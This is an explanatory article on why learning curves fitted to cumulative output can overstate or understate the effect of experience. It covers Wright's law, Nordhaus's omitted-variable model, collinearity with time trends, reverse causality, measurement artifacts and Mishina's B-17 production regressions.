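# Confounds in Estimating Learning Curves from Cumulative Output

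## What is a learning curve, and what does it leave out?

A learning curve is the observed relation between the cost of one unit (or the hours of labor in it) and cumulative output, the total number of units made to date. For aircraft, ships, semiconductors and many other goods, unit cost has tended to fall as cumulative output has grown, often by a similar percentage with each doubling. Firms use the relation to set prices, governments use it to decide which young industries to subsidize, and engineers use it to estimate the cost of machines not yet built in large numbers.

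The name "learning curve" suggests that costs fall because people get better at a job by doing it. People do improve with practice, but a factory at its ten-thousandth unit usually differs from the same factory at its hundredth in other ways too. It runs faster, its machines are newer, and its engineers have had years to simplify the design. A factor that affects cost and moves together with cumulative output is a *confound*, and if an analyst leaves it out, its effect is attributed to experience. This matters to anyone who acts on the estimate. A government that wants cheap solar panels can get them by ordering more if experience brings costs down, but the same orders may do little to lower costs if the reductions come from laboratory research.

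### Wright's law

The usual formula goes back to Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who published it in 1936. Wright's law holds that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative output:

C = C1·Y^(−b)

Here C is the cost of the latest unit, C1 the cost of the first, Y cumulative output, and b the *learning exponent*. If b is 0.322, each doubling of Y multiplies cost by 2^(−0.322), or 0.80. If the first unit costs 100, the second therefore costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the *learning rate*, here 20%. Each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before, so cost falls more and more slowly as output accumulates. Going from the 500th unit to the 1,000th lowers it only from about 13.5 to 10.8. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln C = ln C1 − b·ln Y, a straight line with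 slope −b.

Studies state learning curves in different ways, which complicates comparisons. Aircraft engineers use "80% curve" to mean that cost falls to 80% of its earlier level when cumulative output doubles. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which uses Wright's law to project the cost of parts for power plants that do not yet exist, gives the exponent a negative sign. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, points out a more troublesome difference. Wright's formula described the average cost of all units so far, while J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War aircraft data, applied the same formula to the cost of the latest unit. If the first aircraft costs 100, an 80% curve puts the second at 80 under Crawford's version but at 60 under Wright's, because the first two must average 80.

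The line is not always straight, either. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, examined that question for the research organization RAND. The main difficulty is that a total can follow Wright's law exactly only if all its parts fall at the same rate, and they often do not. Colasuonno cites departmental data in which a doubling of output cut labor per unit to 87.1% of its earlier level in machining but to 75.4% in assembly. If a plant began with its hours split equally between the two, its overall learning rate would fall from about 19% to about 15% over ten doublings, because machining would account for a growing share of the hours. Rates vary far more across products. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, cites a survey of more than 100 studies in which cost after a doubling ranged from 55% of its earlier level to 108%, which is an increase.

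### What Wright measured

The evidence behind the original formula was modest. Wright began studying how cost varied with quantity in 1922, but Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that one sequence of aircraft stopped short of 150 and the other short of 40. Output therefore doubled at most a little over seven times in the first case and a little over five in the second. Wright also assumed that there were no major design changes. The horizontal axis of the graphs showed each aircraft's number in the sequence, but Mishina suspects that Wright was indifferent between cumulative output and output per period. A monthly rate would have been hard to measure because the aircraft were so few and took so long to build.

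Wright's list of causes included workers becoming more proficient, fewer changes disrupting them, machine set-up time being spread over more aircraft, and better tooling and standard procedures allowing the use of less skilled labor. Mishina observes that this closely matches Adam Smith's explanation of the division of labor, which attributed the gains to dexterity, time saved between tasks, and machinery. Smith was explaining the advantages of large-scale operations, and economies of scale depend on how much a plant makes per period, regardless of how much it made before.

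Average hours per aircraft can fall without anyone getting better at the work, because set-up time is spread over more aircraft. If preparing the machines takes 1,000 hours, once, that adds 100 hours to the average for ten aircraft but only 10 hours to the average for a hundred. In *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Thompson (2012) groups Wright's explanations into three and concludes that only one is unambiguously learning by the organization. Thompson adds that Wright took care not to call the result a learning curve. Colasuonno preferred "progress curve" for much the same reason. Workers did learn, but nobody could say how much of the total gain came from their learning.

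### How the curve became a cause

Psychologists had been drawing learning curves for individuals since the start of the twentieth century, and *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) presents Wright's finding as the point at which the psychologists' curve became an economic law. This analogy makes a difference in method easy to miss. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how many times a subject repeats a task, so the direction of cause is clear. In an industry, the number of repetitions depends on orders, which depend on price, which depends on cost.

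The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the causal reading into economic theory. He knew the aircraft figures well, having co-written a RAND memorandum on estimating airframe costs, *Methodology Problems in Airframe Cost-Performance Studies* (Arrow and Arrow, 1950). Growth models of the 1950s treated technical progress as a trend over time, with no further explanation. In a 1962 paper on learning by doing, Arrow objected that such trends were "basically a confession of ignorance" and gave policymakers nothing to act on. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recounts how Arrow was struck by Wright's finding that labor per airframe fell roughly as N^(−1/3), where N is the aircraft's number in the sequence. That exponent implies a learning rate of about 21%. On the causal reading, a government or firm could lower costs by producing more.

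Arrow also concluded from psychology that learning comes from solving new problems rather than repeating old ones. This fits the airframe formula rather badly, because the thousandth copy of an aircraft presents few new problems but adds as much to cumulative output as the tenth.

Business took up the idea by another route, through the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Its founder, Bruce Henderson, described in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* how the firm first borrowed the learning curve to explain why a client in a process industry had cut costs for years but was still only a marginal competitor. Its larger rivals were further down the same curve. In 1966 the consultants compared semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated volume. For some products, prices fell steadily by about 25% each time accumulated volume doubled; for others, they stayed flat for long periods and then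 dropped steeply. BCG named the pattern the "experience curve" and extended it to every kind of cost, although the data were prices. By 1968, Henderson was putting the decline at 20–30% per doubling and saying it went on "in time without limit" (quoted in Thompson).

The strategic advice followed directly. A later BCG retrospective argued that the firm with the largest market share gains experience fastest, so its cost advantage sustains itself. This holds only if experience itself lowers cost. Henderson considered the effect beyond question but admitted that its mechanism had still not been adequately explained. The same article observes that costs fail to fall as expected when firms restrict capital investment, and that firms typically replace labor with capital as they move down the curve. Both remarks suggest that equipment is part of the cause.

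Others made the claim easier to defend by broadening the definition of learning. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964) counts tool engineers, process specialists and technological progress in general as forms of learning. On that definition almost any fall in cost counts as learning, and a manager can no longer tell from the curve whether making more units would lower costs. Governments have nonetheless used the curve to predict that it would. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes how advocates of public support argue that extra production will lower an industry's costs enough for it to compete. Thompson concludes that there was never enough direct evidence to go from a correlation to a theory of organizational learning.

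### Hours, costs, prices and output

Studies of learning curves measure different outcomes. Many use labor hours per unit, which factories recorded carefully and inflation does not affect. Unit cost also includes materials, equipment and overhead. Price further reflects the seller's margin and any discount the buyer negotiated.

Labor hours and price can move very differently in a single plant. Mishina reports that the first production-version B-17 bombers, which Boeing delivered from Seattle in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 direct labor hours each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316, a fall of 89%. The price the government paid fell by only 40%, from $242,200 for the first of these aircraft to $144,824 for the last. Materials made up most of the cost, and the aircraft had improved. Labor hours can also mislead when two firms choose different methods. Colasuonno repeats an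 example of two competing manufacturers with almost identical overall costs. One used many labor hours and few tools, while the other spent heavily on tooling and used 20% less labor, so it would look much better if judged by hours alone.

Economists often use a different outcome, the amount a plant produces from given inputs. A simple production function is

Q = A·K^α·L^(1−α)·Y^γ

where Q is output per period, K is equipment and buildings, L is labor, Y is cumulative output as before, and A is a constant. The exponent γ is the *experience elasticity*: the percentage rise in output for a 1% rise in cumulative output, with labor and capital held fixed. Rearranging gives labor per unit:

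L/Q = (1/A)·(K/L)^(−α)·Y^(−γ)

So hours per unit fall with exponent γ only while equipment per worker, K/L, stays the same. Suppose γ is 0.20, α is 0.30, and equipment per worker grows by 0.4% for every 1% rise in cumulative output. Hours per unit then fall with an exponent of 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.4, or 0.32. The learning curve shows a 20% fall each time cumulative output doubles, but experience alone would have reduced hours by only 13%.

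The learning exponent and the experience elasticity differ even in a plant that buys no new machinery. If the plant holds output constant and needs fewer workers as it improves, each remaining worker has more machinery, and the exponent on hours becomes γ/(1−α), about 0.29 in this example. A learning exponent from one study and an experience elasticity from another therefore estimate different quantities, and they need to be converted before they are averaged or compared.

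### What happens when a factor is missing

Researchers estimate such numbers by *regression*. In the simplest case, they plot the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative output and choose the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Mishina did this for 40 months of B-17 production. The slope was −0.472, which means labor hours fell 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, and the line accounted for about 92% of the variation. Mishina remarks that analysis usually stops at this point.

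A regression with several variables estimates how cost changes with each one while the others in the equation stay constant. It adjusts for nothing outside the equation. When a relevant factor is missing, the result is

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the missing factor) × (how much that factor moves with experience)

The formula follows from substitution. Suppose ln C = a + β·ln Y + θ·Z, where Z is the missing factor, and Z = d + δ·ln Y. Substituting for Z in the first equation gives ln Y a coefficient of β + θδ, which is what the regression estimates. In the equipment example, β is −0.20, θ is −0.30 and δ is 0.4, so the estimate is −0.32. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. A close fit doesn't show that the estimate is right either, because the line fits well precisely when the missing factor tracks experience.

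The estimate can also understate the effect of learning. Suppose the true effect is −0.20, but customers demand a more elaborate product over time, and that pushes the coefficient up by 0.05. The estimate is then −0.15.

Measuring the missing factor and including it in the equation often fails because of *collinearity*, which means the variables move so closely together that their effects cannot be separated. Cumulative output is the sum of past output, so in a growing plant it rises alongside the rate of production. Lafond and colleagues point to a similar problem with a *time trend*, a term for improvement that would have happened over time regardless of output. When production grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative output is also nearly a straight line in time. Including both terms leaves the estimate with a wide margin of error and makes it sensitive to small changes in the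 equation, though it does not in itself cause bias.

Adding a variable is not enough to fix two further problems. In *reverse causality*, lower costs cut prices and so raise sales, so cost drives cumulative output. *Selection* affects which technologies reach the data. Those that never become cheap never become common either, and Clancy notes in *How useful are learning curves, really?* that people forget them.

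The table shows which way each confound usually biases the estimated effect of experience. "Up" means experience appears to lower cost more than it does.

| Confound | Why it distorts the estimate | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse causality | Lower costs cut prices, and sales rise | Up |
| Economies of scale | Output per period grows along with the running total | Up |
| Capital deepening | Equipment per worker grows as production continues | Up |
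| Research and general technical progress | Knowledge from elsewhere arrives while output accumulates | Up |
| Input prices | Materials or wages become cheaper or dearer over the same years | Up if they fall, down if they rise |
| Selection | Weak firms and failed products drop out of the data | Usually up |
| Design changes | Later units are more elaborate and take more work | Down |
| Forgetting | Old output still counts in full after its benefit has faded | Usually down |

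## Can falling costs produce a learning curve without any learning?

Falling costs can produce a learning curve without any learning, as Clancy shows with an imaginary solar industry in which experience has no effect on cost. Unit cost falls by 20% every two years because of basic science, company research or progress in other industries, and makers pass the whole saving on to buyers. Each 20% price cut doubles demand. In 1976 the industry is making 0.2 megawatts (MW) of panels every two years and has made 0.4 MW in total. It sells 0.4 MW over the next two years, bringing the total to 0.8 MW, and 0.8 MW over the two years after that, bringing the total to 1.6 MW. Cumulative output doubles each time cost falls by 20%, so plotting cost against cumulative output on logarithmic scales gives a perfectly straight line with a learning rate of 20%. Extra government orders would still have no effect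 on cost.

The slope of the line depends entirely on how buyers respond to price. If a 20% price cut doubles sales, the *price elasticity of demand* (roughly, the percentage rise in sales for a 1% cut in price) is about 3.1, and the learning exponent of 0.322 is 1 divided by this elasticity. If buyers were less responsive, with an elasticity of 2, the same technical progress would give an exponent of 0.5 and a higher apparent learning rate of 29%.

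### Nordhaus's model

Real industries presumably combine learning with progress from outside, and their sales also grow because populations and incomes grow. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined these factors in a small model to find out what a fitted learning curve would measure.

Suppose output Q has always grown at a steady rate g per year. Adding up all past output gives Y = Q/g, so cumulative output grows at rate g as well. Unit cost follows

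C = C0·e^(−ht)·Y^(−b)

where b is the true learning exponent and h is the yearly rate at which cost falls for every other reason. Nordhaus counts research, inventions, knowledge from other industries and economies of scale under h. Since Y grows at rate g, cost falls each year at the rate

p = h + bg

Price stays proportional to cost, so it falls at the same rate. Demand grows partly because the price falls and partly for reasons unrelated to price. With ε for the price elasticity and z for the unrelated growth,

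g = εp + z

The two equations form a loop, because cost depends on the growth of output and the growth of output depends on cost. Substituting the second into the first gives p = h + b(εp + z). Solving for p, and then for g, gives

p = (h + bz)/(1 − εb)

g = (εh + z)/(1 − εb)

A regression of log cost on log cumulative output recovers the ratio of these two rates, which is the fitted exponent β:

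β = p/g = (h + bz)/(εh + z)

Subtracting the true exponent leaves the bias:

β − b = h(1 − εb)/(εh + z)

When h is positive, the bias is upward as long as εb is below 1. The 2009 paper prints this inequality backwards, but its formula and worked examples agree with the version here. For a true exponent of 0.25, the condition holds at any elasticity below 4. The model already requires εb to be below 1 because it assumes steady growth. If εb were above 1, a 1% fall in cost would raise sales enough to cut cost by more than another 1%, and growth would accelerate without limit.

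Dividing p = h + bg by g gives β = b + h/g, so the fitted exponent exceeds the true one by the rate of outside progress divided by the growth rate of output. This is the general formula for omitted-variable bias, with calendar time as the omitted variable. In a steadily growing industry, outside progress causes the bias, and the response of demand to price affects only its size. If there is no outside progress, the curve gives the right exponent, however strongly buyers respond to price. When there is outside progress, the estimate is too high even if buyers ignore price, because output still grows with population and income while outside progress lowers cost.

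Nordhaus worked through two cases, both with a demand elasticity of 1, demand growth of 4% a year unrelated to price, and outside progress of 1% a year. In the first, there is no learning, so b is 0. Cost falls by 1% a year and output grows by 5%, so the fitted exponent β is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and the industry appears to have a learning rate of 13%. In the second, b is 0.25, a true learning rate of 16%, but β is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, which gives an apparent learning rate of 24%. A government that doubled cumulative output expecting a 24% saving would get 16%.

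Errors of this size matter in the models economists use to plan energy policy. In these models, each new wind turbine or solar panel makes later ones cheaper, so the full cost of one more unit is lower than its price today. Nordhaus calculated that an exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5% a year lower the full cost by 39% to 51%, depending on how fast output grows. If the 0.2 came from an industry like the one in the first case, the whole reduction is spurious, and the model will be unjustifiably biased toward that technology.

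### A test on 34 industries

Nordhaus then fitted learning curves to 34 groups of American industries, including farms, paper, retail trade and computers, using government data that began in 1947 or 1959 and ran to 2007. He measured progress by comparing each industry's price with average hourly earnings, reasoning that a price falling relative to wages indicates rising productivity.

Only 4 of the 34 exponents fell between 0 and 0.5, the range that analysts usually consider plausible. The median was 1.16, which would mean that cost falls by 55% with each doubling, and the largest was 10.1. Nordhaus then added a time trend to each equation. If the original exponents had measured something real about each industry, the new ones should have resembled them, but the correlation between the two sets was 0.009.

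The same thing happened with data for the US nonfarm business sector. For 1948 to 2007, a regression on cumulative output alone gave an exponent of 0.278, which implies a believable learning rate of 17.5%. Adding a time trend raised the exponent to 2.149, splitting productivity growth of about 1% a year into two large effects that nearly cancel. An exponent that large makes sense only if productivity would have fallen by roughly 7% a year without experience.

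Both estimates had misleadingly narrow margins of error. In a summary under the same title, Nordhaus (2011) reports that the simpler equation's errors had a correlation of 0.89 from one year to the next. When an equation errs in the same direction for years, sixty years of data contain far fewer than sixty independent pieces of evidence.

These industries are a hard test for any learning curve, though, because most of them are old and grow slowly, and the bias h/g is largest where growth is slow. Outside progress of 2% a year adds 1.0 to the exponent of an industry that grows at 2%, but only about 0.07 to that of one that grows at 30%. Nordhaus's own formula therefore predicts absurd exponents for mature industries, but estimates for solar panels or memory chips need not be as wrong. Smooth growth also makes the effects of learning and time hard to separate, so the exponents would probably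 have been unstable with a time trend even if learning were strong. The test gives good reason to distrust learning curves fitted to this kind of data, but it cannot show whether the industries learned.

The breadth of the categories is another difficulty, since "retail trade" covers many production processes. Nordhaus replies that the government measures output and prices at this level with great care, and shows that, under certain conditions, the exponent for a whole industry is a weighted average of the exponents for its parts. One condition is that the parts that learn fastest do not also grow fastest. But in Nordhaus's model, faster learning lowers prices and thereby speeds up growth, so that condition is unlikely to hold wherever buyers respond to price.

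### Why a time trend seldom helps

A time trend can separate outside progress from experience only to the extent that the logarithm of cumulative output deviates from a straight line over time. These deviations are usually small, even when production is erratic. Suppose a plant has made 1,000 units and plans to make 200 this year, but a strike limits it to 100. Its output for the year is 50% below plan, but its cumulative output is 1,100 instead of 1,200, which is only 8% below.

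Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how strong this smoothing is. If output grows at an average rate g with random fluctuations, then in the long run

variance of growth in cumulative output ≈ variance of growth in output × tanh(g/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is close to g/2 for ordinary growth rates. At 10% growth a year, the typical fluctuation in cumulative output is only about 22% as large as the one in output. In the team's data on the plastic PVC, the yearly growth rate of output had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and that of cumulative output about 2.

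With so little fluctuation left, two smooth trends are enough to produce a learning curve. The technology scholar Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. If cost falls at a steady rate μ and cumulative output grows at a steady rate r, then ln C = −μt and ln Y = rt, apart from constants. Replacing t by (ln Y)/r gives

ln C = −(μ/r)·ln Y

This is Wright's law with a learning exponent of μ/r. The derivation doesn't require either trend to affect the other. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues checked the identity on 51 products and technologies by estimating μ, r and the exponent separately, and it held well. The table gives five examples from their data.

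| Product | Yearly fall in log cost (μ) | Yearly growth in log cumulative output (r) | μ/r | Exponent fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| PVC | 0.064 | 0.144 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Primary aluminum | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

For solar panels, the fitted exponent adds almost no information to the two average growth rates. Wind turbines fit the identity less well, and their cumulative output grew much less steadily.

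Collinearity of this kind has disrupted many published estimates, several of which Lafond and colleagues review in their wartime study. When Papineau (2006) added a time trend to learning curves for renewable energy, the estimated effect of experience shrank sharply. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) found similar drops in some of their equations. The effect of experience fell less in equations that also included research spending, where the trend mainly reduced the estimated effect of research. Using weekly data from an automobile plant, Levitt and colleagues (2013) obtained opposite signs for time and experience, but the problem disappeared when they used the larger set of daily records. More observations can help with collinearity, but few industries have daily records.

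Better evidence comes from periods in which output stalls, surges or collapses. If a plant makes the same number of units every year, its costs should fall more and more slowly if learning is the cause, but keep falling at the same pace if the cause is steady outside progress. Clancy describes a theoretical model by Auerswald and colleagues (2000) in which output never changes, so lower costs cannot raise it. Firms in the model try random changes to a complicated production process and keep those that work, and this real learning produces something close to a learning curve. Evidence from actual technologies is less favorable to learning. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues cite work by Magee and colleagues (2016), who found costs falling exponentially even in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. However, Magee's team measured experience by the number of patents per year, which is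 a poor substitute for counting units produced. Wartime military production offers a more direct test, because orders rise and fall with events at the front.

### Good forecasts from a false cause

A learning curve may still predict costs well even if experience does not cause them to fall. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested this by using earlier data to forecast costs that were already on record. For each of 51 technologies, they took six years of data and forecast the following years with both Wright's law and what they call Moore's law, which assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

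The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did slightly better overall, and its lead was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. But it had only this slight lead over a method that ignored production altogether, even though the team gave it the actual later figures for cumulative output, which a real forecaster would not have. An earlier comparison by Alberth (2008), using different methods and data, found experience curves far better than a time trend, so the question remains open. The 51 technologies are also not a representative sample, because they come from published experience curves and many are chemicals from an old BCG collection.

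The team distinguishes two uses of such forecasts. For predicting what a technology will cost in a given year if current trends continue, Moore's law is just as good as Wright's law and easier to use. Predicting what would happen if a government doubled production requires Wright's law, and the prediction is valid only if experience actually causes costs to fall. Accurate forecasts under ordinary conditions cannot establish that, because a method that ignores production has been almost as accurate.

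Climate modelers have argued that they need only accurate predictions and can ignore causes. *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni, 2015) examines when this defense works. In one of its scenarios, costs fall only because of research. A 10% rise in the price of energy encourages both research and the building of wind or solar plants. Capacity grows by 20% and costs fall by 1%, so an analyst estimates a learning exponent of 0.05. The government then imposes a tax that raises the energy price by another 20%. The analyst expects capacity to grow by 40% and costs to fall by 2%, and both happen. The forecast succeeds because the tax affects research and capacity in the same proportion as before. If the government had instead bought equipment without raising the energy price, capacity would have grown with no extra research, and costs would have stayed the same.

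In another scenario, the forecast fails even for the tax. A 10% rise in the energy price again increases capacity by 20%, but a chance discovery also cuts cost by 10% in the same period. The lower cost raises capacity by another 20 percentage points. The analyst sees cost fall by 10% while capacity grows by 40%, and estimates an exponent of 0.25. When the tax arrives, capacity grows by 40% as predicted. The analyst expects cost to fall by another 10%, but it stays the same because nobody has made a second discovery.

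Buyers' response to price creates a bias separate from that of any steady trend. Thompson demonstrated this in a simulation summarized in the wartime study by Lafond and colleagues. In the simulation, cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that carried over from one period to the next, and demand responded to price. Fitting learning curves to the simulated data nevertheless produced an apparent effect of experience on cost. A random drop in cost that lasts several years keeps prices low and sales high during those years, and those sales remain in cumulative output permanently. Including a time trend cannot remove this effect, because the trend accounts only for the steady part of growth. The estimate then relies on the irregular part, some of which exists because cost changed first.

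Reverse causality can arise even when buyers do not respond to price. During the Second World War, the American military paid for aircraft largely on the basis of cost, and the course of the fighting determined how many it needed. But officials chose which factories would build them, and they favored the plants they expected to deliver fastest. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) reports that conventional learning-curve regressions on these plants show clear signs of reverse causality, including substantial "pre-trends", meaning that productivity growth already differed between plants before the extra production that was supposed to explain the differences. Military need can therefore serve as a natural experiment only if the analyst isolates the part of each plant's orders that was unrelated to its efficiency.

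Correcting for reverse causality does not always lower the estimated learning rate. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues devised a method that relies on changes in capacity with outside causes, such as energy prices or policy. It gave a higher learning rate for solar panels than the usual regression and almost the same rate for wind turbines. A likely reason is that capacity also varies for reasons unrelated to cost or policy, and this noise flattens the line fitted by the usual regression. The corrected rates, which are meant for climate models, include the effects of research and anything else that responds to the same prices and policies as capacity. The higher rate for solar panels therefore does not prove that their makers learned more from production.

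### Curves that come from the arithmetic

The way a factory counts its hours can produce a false learning curve, even without outside progress or responsive buyers. Ilzetzki points out that aircraft typically took more than a month to build, so dividing one month's hours by that month's deliveries badly misstates productivity at the start and end of a production run.

Suppose each aircraft takes three months to build and requires 1,000 hours of work each month, and a new plant starts 10 aircraft in its first month, 20 in its second, 30 in its third and so on. The plant delivers its first 10 aircraft at the end of the third month. Workers spend 60,000 hours that month on the 60 aircraft under construction, so dividing the month's hours by its deliveries gives 6,000 hours per aircraft. The same calculation gives 4,500, 4,000 and 3,750 hours for the next three months. Cumulative deliveries rise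 from 10 to 100 over this period, and the plant appears to have a learning rate of about 13%, although every aircraft took exactly 3,000 hours. Ilzetzki avoided this error by using a figure that wartime plants had to report, the total hours spent on the last aircraft delivered each month.

Output also appears on both sides of many learning-curve equations. An analyst divides hours by output to get hours per unit, then adds the same output to the cumulative total. Suppose 10,000 hours produced 100 units but a clerk recorded 110. Hours per unit would appear to be about 91 instead of 100, and cumulative output would be overstated by 10. The recording error moves the point down and to the right, as learning would. The effect is strongest early on, when one month's output is a large part of the total. An analyst can remove the direct overlap by counting only output from earlier periods. Lafond,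 Bailey and colleagues did this for their 51 technologies, assuming that experience takes some time to affect cost.

A more common difficulty is that records rarely go back to the first unit. Suppose an industry has a true learning rate of 20% and made 1,000 units before the data begin. As the recorded total goes from 100 to 1,000, the analyst counts more than three doublings, but the true total goes from 1,100 to 2,000, which is less than one doubling. Cost falls by about 17.5%, and the analyst spreads this over too many doublings and reports a learning rate of less than 6%.

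The usual correction estimates the missing output by dividing the first recorded year's output by its growth rate, using the formula Y = Q/g from Nordhaus's model. Nordhaus used this correction, as did Lafond, Bailey and colleagues. If an industry made 100 units in the first year and was growing by 10% a year, the formula adds 1,000 earlier units. At 1% growth it adds 10,000, and cumulative output then rises so slowly that even a small yearly improvement implies a very large exponent. Milk, whose output grew by less than 1% a year, has an estimated exponent of 2.59, or a learning rate of 83%. The correction also assumes that output grew exponentially before the records began, so cumulative output follows a smooth path from the start and is even harder to distinguish from a time trend. The wartime study by Lafond and colleagues used historical statistics instead, because steady growth described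 military production poorly.

One way to find such artifacts is to run the analysis on data in which learning is impossible. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, did this for a related question, whether organizations such as hospitals and satellite launchers learn more from their failures than from their successes. Researchers commonly answer it by regressing the outcome of each attempt on the numbers of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder randomly generated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. In one such data set, each past failure appeared to lower the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, and the result was statistically significant. They repeated the exercise 1,000 times, and most of the results were statistically significant.

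Between the third failure and the fourth, the number of past failures stays at three while the number of past successes rises with every attempt. The stretch always ends in a failure, so that failure comes when the success count is at its highest. The same is true of every stretch between failures, so the regression associates more past successes with a greater risk of failure. Because the overall risk is not rising, the regression offsets this by associating more past failures with a lower risk.

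Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day of surgery as a failure. With the standard method, hospitals appeared to learn from these deaths, but the effect was only half as large as the one the method produced from random data. They also tested whether a death affected the next operation at the same center. Learning from failure would have lowered the next patient's risk, but it was about 0.8 percentage points higher, against an average of about 1%. They do not conclude that such learning never happens, and they note that earlier studies used different controls, which may have weakened the artifact.

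Bennett and Snyder's result does not transfer directly to ordinary learning curves, which use a single running total. When they left out the count of failures, the false effect disappeared from their example. They also identify a more general problem. A running total can contain a random walk, a series in which every chance event has a permanent effect, and standard significance tests are unreliable for such a series. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues ran a related diagnostic test on 51 technologies, and for about half of them it indicated that the usual regression might be linking two unrelated drifting series. They switched to comparing yearly changes in cost with yearly changes in cumulative output, but they acknowledge that this is a poor solution because cumulative output grows by nearly the same percentage every year.

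## Is the cause experience or the rate of production?

A plant that has made many units in total is usually also making many per month, and a high monthly rate can lower costs by itself. Managers can spread set-up work over more units, give each worker a narrower task and justify buying special-purpose machines. These economies of scale last only while orders stay high. A new firm can match them by building an equally large plant, but to match another firm's experience it would have to produce for years or hire people who already have it.

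Monthly and cumulative output rise together while a plant is expanding. During the first 31 months in which Boeing's Seattle plant delivered production-version B-17s, the correlation between the two was 0.966. Falling costs over those months could therefore be explained by either experience or a higher rate of production.

### How scale enters the slope

The production function from the first section assumed that doubling both labor and equipment doubles output. An extra exponent, s, relaxes that assumption:

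Q = A·Y^γ·(K^α·L^(1−α))^s

If s is 1.25, doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. To find labor per unit, write the bracket as (K/L)^α·L, solve for L and divide by Q:

L/Q = A^(−1/s)·(K/L)^(−α)·Y^(−γ/s)·Q^(1/s − 1)

Hours per unit now fall with experience with exponent γ/s and vary with current output with exponent 1/s − 1, which is negative when s is above 1. Suppose γ is 0.20, s is 1.25 and equipment per worker stays constant. The exponent for experience is then 0.16, a learning rate of about 10%, and the exponent on current output is −0.20. If output grows at a steady rate, cumulative output grows at the same rate, and a regression that leaves out current output adds the two effects together, giving a learning exponent of 0.36 and a learning rate of 22%. With no learning, it would still give an exponent of 0.20 and a learning rate of 13%.

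The bias has the opposite sign if s is below 1, for example because workers crowd each other in a building of fixed size. Including current output in the regression removes the bias in principle, but the estimate is precise only if monthly and cumulative output sometimes diverge. This is clearest when orders fall, because monthly output drops while cumulative output keeps rising.

### The B-17 at Boeing's Plant No. 2

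The production rate fell late in the B-17 program. Mishina chose the program because one plant made essentially one product for one customer, over too short a period for general technical progress to matter much. Boeing's Plant No. 2 delivered 5 production-version aircraft in September 1941, was delivering 100 a month by July 1942 and reached 362 in March 1944. Boeing then began converting the plant to the larger B-29, and deliveries fell to 100 in December 1944. Direct labor per airframe had fallen by 89% to 15,316 hours by August 1944, but rose by 39% to 21,357 hours in December.

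The simple learning curve cannot reproduce that rise, because cumulative output never falls. Its errors follow a clear pattern throughout 1944. Mishina therefore added the number of aircraft delivered that month, to capture economies of scale, and the value of the plant's equipment and buildings divided by total direct labor hours, to capture the replacement of labor by capital.

Mishina also tried three measures of experience: elapsed time, cumulative output and the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. The reasoning behind the third measure is that a plant has to reorganize to reach a new record and keeps the improved organization when output later falls. Mishina calls this "learning by stretching".

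The table gives the estimated percentage change in hours per airframe for a 1% rise in each variable.

| Measure of experience in the equation | Cumulative output | Record monthly output | Current monthly output | Capital per labor hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output, no other variables | −0.472 | – | – | – |
| Cumulative output | −0.291 | – | −0.371 | −0.488 |
| Record output | – | −0.530 | −0.285 | −0.567 |
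| Both | −0.052 | −0.444 | −0.292 | −0.547 |

Mishina's estimated learning rate falls from 27.9% to 18.3% when the regression includes current output and capital per labor hour, and to 3.5% when it also includes record output. Mishina cannot distinguish this last estimate from zero, because the exponent has a standard error of 0.065 and could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.18.

These estimates are hard to interpret because the monthly rate was partly a result of falling hours. The number of direct workers peaked at 21,083 in February 1942 and then fluctuated around 17,000, while the government wanted every bomber Boeing could make. With a fixed number of workers and unlimited orders, halving the hours per aircraft doubles output, whatever caused the reduction. The regression then attributes some of the effect of learning to the monthly rate. The coefficient of −0.371 on current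 output corresponds to an s of 1.59, which would mean that doubling labor and equipment triples output. Economies of scale that large seem unlikely, especially since Mishina argues from the plant's history that high output resulted from greater efficiency.

The same difficulty affects record output. The economist Ross Thomson, commenting on Mishina's study when it was published, suggested that earlier learning may have caused both the new records and the savings in labor. Record output would then predict hours well without causing them to fall.

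The definitions of the variables create another problem. Hours per airframe are labor divided by output, and the capital variable is capital divided by labor. Multiplying these two and monthly output together gives the capital stock, because labor and output cancel. If the capital stock had been constant, current output and capital per labor hour would have fully determined hours per airframe, leaving nothing for any measure of experience to explain. The stock did change, so the equations are not true merely by definition, but a smaller coefficient on cumulative output does not by itself show that experience mattered less.

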